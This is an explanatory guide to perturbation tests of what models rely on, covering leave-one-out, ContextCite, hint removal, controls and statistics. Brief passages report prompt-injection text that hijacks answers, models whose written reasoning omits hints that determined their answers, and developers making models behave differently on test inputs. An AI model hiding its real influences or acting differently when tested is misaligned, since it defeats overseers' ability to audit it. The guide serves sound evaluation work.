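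Deleting a word can do much more than remove the information in it. Without "not", "the drug is not safe" means the opposite, and without "drug" it is no longer a sentence. Every deletion also shortens the text and moves the later words to earlier positions. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John.

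The answer can also change when the tester changes nothing, because most systems choose each token partly at random. Always choosing the most probable token removes this randomness, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, small rounding differences between runs can still change which one is chosen, and one different token can lead to a different answer.

### Leaving out one passage at a time

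Many systems look up passages relevant to a question and give them to the model along with it. Leave-one-out measures how much an answer depends on each passage:

1. Give the model the question and all the passages, and save its answer.
2. Compute the log-probability of that answer, which is the sum of the natural logarithms of its tokens' probabilities.
3. Delete one passage and compute the log-probability of the same answer again, without letting the model write a new one.
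4. Record the drop, restore the passage, and repeat for each of the others.

Suppose the answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, so its overall probability is 0.72. If deleting a passage lowers the second token's probability to 0.1, the overall probability falls to 0.09, and the passage's score is ln(0.72/0.09) = 2.08. The same steps work for single sentences or words.

Keeping the answer fixed avoids the randomness of generating a new one, and each deletion takes only one run. Letting the model answer repeatedly with and without the passage shows what users would see and doesn't require access to probabilities, but it takes many runs. If 18 of 20 answers are "1932" with the passage and 14 of 20 without it, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

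Scoring a fixed answer can mislead in other ways. Deleting a passage may make the model more likely to write "it opened in 1932" than "the bridge opened in 1932", which lowers the score of the original wording although the year is the same. Scoring only the tokens for the year mostly avoids this. Earlier parts of the answer can also hide a passage's influence on later parts. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, an answer states that a man was born in 1990 and is 34 years old. The model can work out his age from the first half of the answer, so deleting the passage with his birth year barely changes the score of the second half.

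Leave-one-out fails completely when two passages state the same fact. Suppose passages A and B both give the year a bridge opened, 1932, and passage C describes its paint:

| Passages the model reads | Probability of "1932" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.95 | |
| B and C | 0.95 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.95 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.95 | 0 |
| C only | 0.05 | 2.94 |

All three passages score zero, as they would if the model had answered from memory, but its answer depends on having either A or B. The scan with two shadows had the same problem, because either shadow was enough.

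Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens in long documents, where a figure from a chart may reappear in the text or the summary. In 19.5% of the questions they tested from one benchmark, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the place that the benchmark's makers had marked. Among financial reports, the share was about half. They took questions of this kind that each model had answered correctly, and hid first the marked place and then every copy they had found:

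| Model | Questions | Still correct, marked place hidden | Still correct, all known copies hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |

The samples are small, but the gap is large for every model. The answers that models still gave with all known copies hidden may have come from memory, guesses, or copies that nobody had found. Human reviewers found copies in 2 of 15 questions from this benchmark that Yuan and colleagues had labelled as having none.

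Hiding every copy of the fact shows whether the answer depends on it, but as Yuan and colleagues point out, it can't show which copy the model used. Changing the year in passage A alone would show which passage the model follows when the two give different years, but not which one it used when they agreed.

### Fitting a linear model to random removals

ContextCite deletes many sentences at once, in random combinations:

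1. Delete each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. Compute p, the probability of the original answer given the remaining sentences.
3. Convert p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
4. Repeat with new random deletions, typically 32 times in all.
5. Fit a lasso that predicts the converted value from which sentences were present. Its weights are the sentences' scores.

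Thirty-two runs can be enough for a text of 100 sentences because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and the lasso sets most weights to zero. Leave-one-out needs a run for every sentence. One of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' datasets uses whole Wikipedia articles, which would require 166 runs per article on average and 872 for the longest.

In the bridge example, the converted value is 2.94 if A or B is present and −2.94 if both are missing. With enough random deletions and no penalty on the weights, the best linear fit is −1.47 + 2.94A + 2.94B, where A and B are 1 if the passage is present and 0 if not:

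| Passages present | Actual value | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.94 | 4.42 |
| A or B alone | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| Neither | −2.94 | −1.47 |

ContextCite therefore identifies both passages, which leave-one-out missed. It correctly predicts that deleting both lowers the value by 5.89. But it predicts that deleting only one lowers the value by 2.94, though the true effect is zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated information can make the linear model inaccurate, and suggest checking its predictions on a few random deletions held out from the fit.

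The ContextCite paper tested its method on two language models and three datasets, using the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities. It also measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when the top-ranked sentences were deleted. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on gradients, similarity of meaning, and attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. It also matched or beat leave-one-out overall, although leave-one-out by definition finds the single sentence whose deletion lowers the answer's probability most.

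The ContextCite paper also tests whether the method ranks planted text first when that text contains instructions that hijack the model's answer. It reports an overall success rate above 95%, but the detailed results vary. The rate was about 99% for 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and 90% and 85% for two much smaller sets of attacks on Phi-3-mini. A planted instruction is also easy to identify, because one sentence determines the whole answer and usually isn't repeated elsewhere in the text.

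Later methods address either the linear assumption or the amount of computation. *SPEX* (2025) adds terms for combinations of inputs and predicts the effects of removal better than linear methods. In the bridge example, a single product term is enough, since −2.94 + 5.89A + 5.89B − 5.89AB is exact. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out with less computation, for example by running a smaller model in place of the original, but the smaller model's scores are less faithful. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley values for whole documents. The paper acknowledges that it assumes independent documents. This is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

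*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that needs no new deletions for each answer. AT2 learns from 64,000 runs with random deletions how to combine a model's attention weights, giving some more weight than others, to predict the effects of removing text. It can then score a new answer in less than half the time of one run, about as accurately as methods that need 32 or more runs. During training, AT2 removes text by blocking the model from attending to it, which avoids joining unrelated sentences. But AT2 still adds up a separate score for each source, so repeated facts should cause it the same trouble they cause ContextCite.

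### Questions cut to one word, and shuffled sentences

Deleting most of the words in a question can leave a model's answer unchanged and even raise its confidence. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a method they called input reduction, which deletes the words that seem least important, one after another, as long as the model's answer stays the same. One model read a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when only the word "did" remained, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

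Questions about paragraphs shrank to 2.3 words on average. People could no longer answer most of them, and their score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 81 to 32. Feng and colleagues also asked people to choose between a reduced question and one cut at random to the same length, and people showed almost no preference.

The surviving words are therefore a poor explanation of the original answer. The model may still have used the rest of the full question, because the search selects deletions that preserve the answer and a one-word question is very unlike the training data. Feng and colleagues also trained the models to be uncertain about reduced questions. Questions about paragraphs then shrank only to 5.0 words, while accuracy on full questions barely changed, from 77.4% to 78.0%.

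One of their examples is better evidence of a fault. A paragraph names the practice grounds of two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question is where the Broncos practised. Deleting "Broncos" left the model's answer unchanged, although the question no longer identified a team. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would be a cleaner test, because the new question is normal and has a different correct answer.

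In several 2021 studies, researchers shuffled words instead of deleting them. Pham and colleagues found that classifiers built on BERT, an early pre-trained language model, still gave most of their correct answers when the words in the test sentences were randomly shuffled. Sinha and colleagues pre-trained models on shuffled sentences, which still did well on many standard tasks after further training on normal text.

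These studies show that many of the tasks barely required word order. The words "terrible" and "film" are enough to recognise a bad review, whatever order they appear in. The studies do not show that the models were unable to use word order, which would require testing them on pairs such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The 2018 and 2021 results are weak evidence about current models, because the older systems had to choose a label or a phrase for any input, whereas a current chat model can reply that a question makes no sense.

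### Edits with a known correct response

A tester can avoid broken text by making edits that leave a normal question with a known answer. Suppose a shop uses 3 kilowatt-hours for each hour it is open, and the question is how much it uses in 9 hours. Two faulty models would respond differently to the edits:

| Edit | Correct answer | Model that memorised the answer | Model that multiplies every number |
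|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Reword the question | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Add "The shop has 2 doors" | 27 | 27 | 54 |
| Change 9 hours to 11 | 33 | 27 | 33 |

Each faulty model passes some of the tests, so a tester needs both edits that should change the answer and edits that should not. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question is another edit that should not change the answer. The tester should compare the content of the chosen options rather than their letters, which may change.

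*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested whether rewording a question changes a model's answer, using 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 paraphrases. A flip is a change in the answer between yes and no when only the question's wording changes, such as from "pneumothorax" to "collapsed lung". Flip rates ranged from 3% to 37%, depending on the model and the dataset. Replacing a word with a synonym caused flips in 6% to 8% of cases, while changes such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" caused them in 25% to 35%.

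Some of these flips may be reasonable, because "any sign" arguably requires less evidence. A language model had checked that each paraphrase would have the same answer for every possible X-ray, but a second model's judgements differed in 8% of a sample, which is higher than the lowest flip rates in the study.

A low flip rate can also mean that a model ignores the image. A model that always answers "no" never flips. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore also replaced the X-rays with grey images and with other patients' X-rays:

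| Model | Flips, all Boston questions | Flips, questions about presence | Same answer with grey image | New answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7% | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6% | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |

The study concludes that relying less on the image may partly explain why some models are consistent. The last three columns fit this, but in the first column the larger model flips more often. The columns cover different sets of questions, and the study may have counted flips sometimes per paraphrase and sometimes per question. The recommendation to test both wording and image is sound, but the evidence for a trade-off is weak.

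### Changing a fact the model already knows

Leave-one-out works poorly for facts that the model learned in training, because the model may give the same answer even with every passage removed. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, instead take a value, usually a year, that appears in both the passages and the model's answer, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask again. They conclude that the model used the passages if it gives the false value, and that it answered from memory if it gives the original one.

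Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable answers kept the old value, with the lowest rate for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the highest for Llama-3.1-8B. At first, only the text of the passages was edited, not the titles, and correcting this roughly halved the rates. If the tester misses a copy of the old value, a model that repeats it will seem to be answering from memory.

The rates also depend on how believable the false value is. Qwen2.5-14B kept the old year in 8.5% of cases when the new one was 2 to 5 years away, and in 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years away. In the main test, with changes of 18 to 40 years, the rate was 13.3%. This model also often gave the false year but added that the passage seemed wrong and gave the true year. Abbas and colleagues count these 140 answers as using the passages. Leaving them out would raise the rate from 13.3% to 20%.

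The edit creates a conflict between the passage and the model's memory that did not exist in the original text. The test shows which one the model follows when they disagree, but both may have supported the original answer. This may partly explain why leave-one-out agreed poorly with the test. Abbas and colleagues found that, given one answer from memory and one based on the passages, leave-one-out would correctly identify which was which 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

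Citations were no better as evidence, because the four largest models cited a passage in 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as in their other answers.

### Removing a hint

Testers can use the same approach to check a model's account of its own reasoning. They add a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, let the model write out its reasoning and answer, then remove the hint and ask again. If the answer reliably changes, the hint influenced it, and they can check whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

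Suppose 100 questions each include a hint that points to a wrong option. The model chooses the hinted option 10 times without the hints and 45 times with them. Apart from random variation, the hints must have changed at least 35 answers. If the reasoning mentions the hint in only 15 cases, at least 20 answers changed because of a hint that the reasoning left out.

The model has to write new reasoning after the tester removes the hint. If the tester keeps the old reasoning, which already argues for A, removing the hint may barely lower the probability of A. The same problem arose with the man's age, where an earlier part of the answer hid the passage's influence.

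An omission shows that the written reasoning is incomplete, but not that the model deliberately hid anything. Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that it affected the answer, since the model might have answered the same way without it.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, cite a 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which found that models left out hints that had determined their answers. Li and colleagues tried to improve such reports through training. They added hints to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and recorded how removing each hint affected the answers of Qwen3-8B. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change and what it would become:

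| Model making the predictions | Prediction entirely correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although Li and colleagues chose the examples so that about half the answers changed. Its score seems too low, because predicting no change should have been right about half the time. It may have lost points for not using the expected wording.

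Li and colleagues interpret Qwen3-8B's advantage over Llama-3.1-8B as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings, but shared knowledge could explain it more simply. To predict what the original Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint, the trained copy could ignore the hint and answer the question itself. The two would usually agree because they learned the same facts, while Llama-3.1-8B would make different mistakes. Giving Llama-3.1-8B the original model's answers to similar questions without hints would show how much of the gap comes from this difference in knowledge.

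The training also covered predictions about one simple kind of hint, and the trained copy described the original model rather than itself. So the copy's accuracy is little evidence that a model would mention a hint unprompted while reasoning about a new question. To test this, a tester still has to remove the hint and compare the answers.

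## Controls and repeat runs

Suppose masking one region of an X-ray lowers a classifier's accuracy by 3 percentage points. Masking any region of that size might do the same, so the tester needs a control, which is a comparison with a known right answer. The drop might also disappear with other test images or after retraining, so the tester has to repeat the test.

### Noise inputs

A negative control tests an input that is known not to matter. For tabular data, the tester can add a column of random numbers before training, then score it alongside the real inputs. If a real input scores no higher than the random column, the test hasn't shown that the input matters.

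One noise column is too few. Suppose three noise columns score −0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and three real inputs score 0.40, 0.06 and 0.03. A tester who added only the first noise column would accept all three real inputs, even though the third scores lower than one of the other noise columns. If a useless input behaves like the noise, it has a 1 in 4 chance of scoring higher than all of three noise columns and a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of 19.

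Shuffled copies of real columns make good noise inputs because they keep the original values. The tester should score them on held-out data, as with the real inputs.

An important input should score higher than the noise columns, but a higher score doesn't prove that an input is useful. A useless input may be correlated with a useful one, which can inflate its score under free shuffling. The noise columns are unrelated to all the other inputs, so their scores don't reflect this effect.

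### Random masks of equal size

With an image model, the tester can compare the effect of masking the region of interest with the effect of masking random regions of the same total size. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, an audit of shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. They planted the shortcuts by choosing unbalanced training sets. In one set, 14,500 of the 15,000 images of healthy tissue came from one group of hospitals and 14,500 of the 15,000 tumour images came from another, so a network could do well by recognising the hospital.

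For each task, they also trained a reference network on roughly balanced data and another network to predict the shortcut attribute, such as the hospital group. They then compared the attribution maps of these two networks and the audited network. They defined task regions as those supporting the audited network's agreement with the reference network, after removing what the attribute network explained. Shortcut regions were those supporting its agreement with the attribute network, after removing what the reference network explained.

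They divided each image into 256 cells and masked 32 of them. They also repeated the test with a finer grid of 3,136 cells. These are the changes in accuracy for ResNet-50, in percentage points:

| Task (planted shortcut) | Task regions | Shortcut regions | Random regions | Task regions, fine grid | Random regions, fine grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour (gender) | −10.5 | −0.7 | −2.4 | −10.1 | −5.1 |
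| Type of bird | −26.5 | +1.3 | −8.7 | −26.3 | −7.7 |
| Fluid around the lungs (sex) | −4.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −5.1 | −9.5 |
| Tumour in tissue (hospital group) | −6.2 | −4.1 | −5.9 | −6.0 | −24.2 |
| Melanoma (source of the image) | −2.5 | −0.3 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −10.6 |

With the coarse grid, melanoma was the only case in which random masking hurt accuracy more than task masking did. But for tumours the two effects differed by only 0.3 points, while the effect of random masking had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across training runs. The tumour result is therefore no evidence that the task regions mattered more than others.

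With the fine grid, random masking hurt more in three of the five rows, and by 18 points for tumours. Achara and colleagues suspect that these masked images were too unlike the training data, which is the problem behind missingness bias. The shape of the masks may also have contributed. Each fine cell is 4 pixels wide, so a random mask scatters small holes over the whole image, while the top-ranked cells are probably more clustered. Using the mask from a different image would be a fairer control, as with attribution maps.

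The comparison between shortcut and random regions is uneven too. The shortcut masks avoided the top task cells, but the random masks avoided only the top shortcut cells, so about a seventh of each random mask covered task cells. This may partly explain why masking the shortcut regions did less harm.

Tests of vision-language models need the same control. In *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning*, Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues (2025) masked the regions that a dataset of 1,611 images marks as relevant to its questions. GPT-4o's answers changed in 74.7% of cases, but they also changed in 58.0% when the mask covered a random region elsewhere, so the content of the relevant regions explains only about 17 points. Chaturvedi and colleagues counted an answer as changed if its similarity to the original fell below a threshold, so some changes may have been only rewording. Asking each question twice about the unmasked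 image would show how many.

### Planted shortcuts

A test that never detects anything passes every negative control. A positive control can expose this failure, because the tester plants a shortcut that the model will use and checks that the test finds it.

Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes, and the tester adds a column that matches the label in 90% of the rows. If the trained model relies only on this column, shuffling it should lower accuracy from 90% to 50%. Columns that match the label less often show how small an effect the test can detect. If the column matches in only 52% of the rows, shuffling it should lower accuracy by 2 points, which is less than the typical sampling error of 3.5 points for 200 test examples.

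The tester also has to confirm that the model learned the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022) added a hospital tag to every training X-ray of a pre-pubertal child's hand. After training, they added the tag to X-rays that the network had assigned to other age groups and measured how often its answer switched to "pre-puberty". They treated a network as relying on a planted signal if more than 85% of answers switched, and as normal if no signal switched 10% or more. This check is itself a perturbation test, and it worked because they knew which signal to insert.

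They mainly asked whether other kinds of explanation, including gradient maps, would reveal a shortcut to somebody who didn't know about it. They did not test shuffling or removal. Besides the tag, they planted a striped pattern and a blurred background, and they also used knee X-rays and dog photographs.

When the tag was in the image, the maps usually highlighted it, but they did this for normal networks too. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it. The method would have seemed to work if they had run only the positive control. None of the four types of map reliably revealed the blur.

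They also conclude that maps of images without the tag do not reveal the shortcut, but their evidence is less clear. For the hand X-rays, three of the four methods produced maps that differed between the two kinds of network, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their scale. Comparing the maps of two normal networks from separate training runs would show whether a difference of that size also occurs without the shortcut.

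In one study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Those who had not been told about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who had been told, only the people using a method that tests for a concept chosen in advance rejected them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

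Shuffling and removal have a similar limitation, because a tester can alter only what somebody has thought of as an input. Sliding a grey patch across tagged images could reveal an unexpected tag, but it would probably miss a blur that covers the whole background. A successful positive control therefore shows only that the test can find shortcuts like the planted one. A developer can also make a model behave differently on artificial test inputs, so a test that finds no problem is weaker evidence when the developer has a reason to hide something.

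### What to repeat

A score can vary for three reasons, and each calls for a different kind of repetition:

| Source of variation | What to repeat | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The shuffle | Shuffle the input again | The model and the test examples |
| The test sample | Draw new samples from the test examples, with replacement, and recompute the score | The model |
| The training run | Train again from new random seeds, and on resampled data if the claim is about the data | The training procedure |

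Resampling the test examples takes little compute, because the tester can record the average rise in loss for each example and resample these numbers without running the model again. If one patient provided several examples, the tester should resample patients rather than individual examples.

Extra shuffles can't reduce the variation from the test sample or the training run. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 0.2 from the shuffle, 0.5 from the test sample and 1 from the training run. With 100 shuffles of one model, the total standard deviation is √(0.02² + 0.5² + 1²) = 1.12. With ten shuffles of each of ten models, on the same test sample, it is √(0.02² + 0.5² + 0.32²) = 0.59. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) found in its analysis of permutation scores that the limited size of the test sample added more variance than the limited number of shuffles.

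A hospital doesn't need to retrain its diagnostic model to find out what the model relies on, but retraining matters for claims about the training procedure or the data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that existing confidence intervals for permutation importance assume a fixed model, and recommends computing the scores on several fitted models to capture the variation from training.

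The tester should vary every random element of training. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks for each setting, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the data, only the dropout (units that training switches off at random), or all three. They compared attributions between networks that had similar accuracy and gave the same answer for the example. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally agreed least about the most important inputs, so a tester who changed only the order of the data could underestimate the variation. The three sources differed less on images.

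Models trained on resampled data share many examples, so their scores are not independent and the usual standard error is too small. The R package *xplainfi* (2026) offers the Nadeau–Bengio correction, which replaces the usual variance of the mean, s²/k, with

(1/k + n_test/n_train) × s²

where k is the number of splits and s is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose 15 random splits, each with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, give an average score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.83. The correction raises the factor from 1/15 to 1/15 + 1/4, and the interval then runs from −0.22 to 1.22, so the score is no longer clearly above zero. More splits would help little, because the 1/4 doesn't shrink.

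### Testing many inputs

If ten inputs are useless and a tester checks each independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. Three common corrections lower the thresholds. Here are the six smallest p-values from a made-up test of ten inputs, with the threshold for each:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
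| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 0.120 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests and accepts two inputs. Holm's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests remaining, stops at the first failure, and accepts three. Both keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, and Holm's method never accepts fewer inputs, so it is usually the better choice.

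The Benjamini–Hochberg method sets a threshold for each p-value by multiplying 0.05 by the p-value's rank, counted from the smallest, and dividing by the number of tests. It finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and accepts that input and all those with smaller p-values, which makes five inputs here. It allows more false positives, but is designed to keep their expected share among the accepted inputs at or below 5%. This suits a search for candidates that somebody will test again. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way, and correlated inputs may violate this condition.

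The number of tests includes every variant the tester tried. Someone who scores ten inputs with three replacement values and two metrics has run 60 tests, even if they report only the most striking result. Correcting for the number of tests cannot repair p-values that were wrong to begin with, such as those from freely shuffling correlated inputs.

### Equally accurate models with opposite scores

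Retraining can reverse a ranking even if the accuracy stays the same. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and the target is their average plus noise with a variance of 0.1. One training run produces a model that outputs x₁, and another produces one that outputs x₂:

| Model | Error | Rise, x₁ shuffled | Rise, x₂ shuffled | Rise, both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
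| x₁ | 0.105 | 1.99 | 0 | 1.99 |
| x₂ | 0.105 | 0 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.99 |

The first two models are equally accurate, but a tester would call x₂ useless in one and essential in the other, as happened with the identical columns earlier. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) reports a similar swap among sparse linear models, in which input 599 replaced input 600 and had a similar importance score.

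Fisher and colleagues deal with this by studying all the good models at once. They count a model as good if it belongs to a chosen class and its expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. They define model class reliance as the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on an input among these models. The set of good models is called a Rashomon set, after the film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

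In the example, let the class be all models of the form wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂, let the reference be the average of the two inputs, and let ε be 0.005. Across the good models, reliance on each input, measured as a ratio of errors, ranges from 1 to 20. Reliance on the pair, shuffled together, ranges only from 20 to 21. All the good models therefore rely on the pair, but some do not use x₁ and others do not use x₂.

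If the upper end of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the input, so it can be dropped with little loss in performance. Every good model relies heavily on the input if the lower end is high. The range depends on the tolerance ε. With an ε of 0.001, the range for x₁ narrows to between 2.5 and 11.

An input's measured importance also depends on the class of model. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compared a set of good decision trees with a mixed set that included boosted trees and neural networks. For one input, most of the decision trees had a scaled importance near 0 or near 1, while many models in the mixed set fell between 0.25 and 0.6.

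Nobody can compute the full range for a large network. Fisher and colleagues called this an open problem for neural networks, because even finding the single best network remains unsolved. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, report that computing the whole set takes immense memory and time even for small decision trees, and offer a faster approximation. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents what it calls the first approximation for computer vision, but only for networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples.

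A tester can train perhaps ten networks from different seeds, discard any that are clearly less accurate, and report the lowest and highest scores. This range will usually be too narrow, because training produces some good models more often than others. If training penalises large weights, every run in the example above might end near 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the tester would never see the models that ignore one input. The tester could search directly for the lower end of the range for x₁ by training some networks with an added penalty for relying on it. Even ten runs are too expensive for a language model that costs millions to train, so the tester should limit claims to the model tested.

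### What a report should state

A report of an importance test should state:

- the question, and whether the answer concerns one trained model, the training procedure or the data
- the exact model version and the test data, including whether the model had trained on them
- how the tester grouped and altered the inputs, with the replacement value, step size or prompt
- the metric, its baseline value, and the treatment of refusals and unusable answers
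- the inputs' correlations with each other, and the results of shuffling or removing correlated inputs together
- the results of at least one negative and one positive control
- the number of shuffles, test examples and training runs, with the spread from each source
- the number of inputs and test variants tried, and the correction for multiple testing
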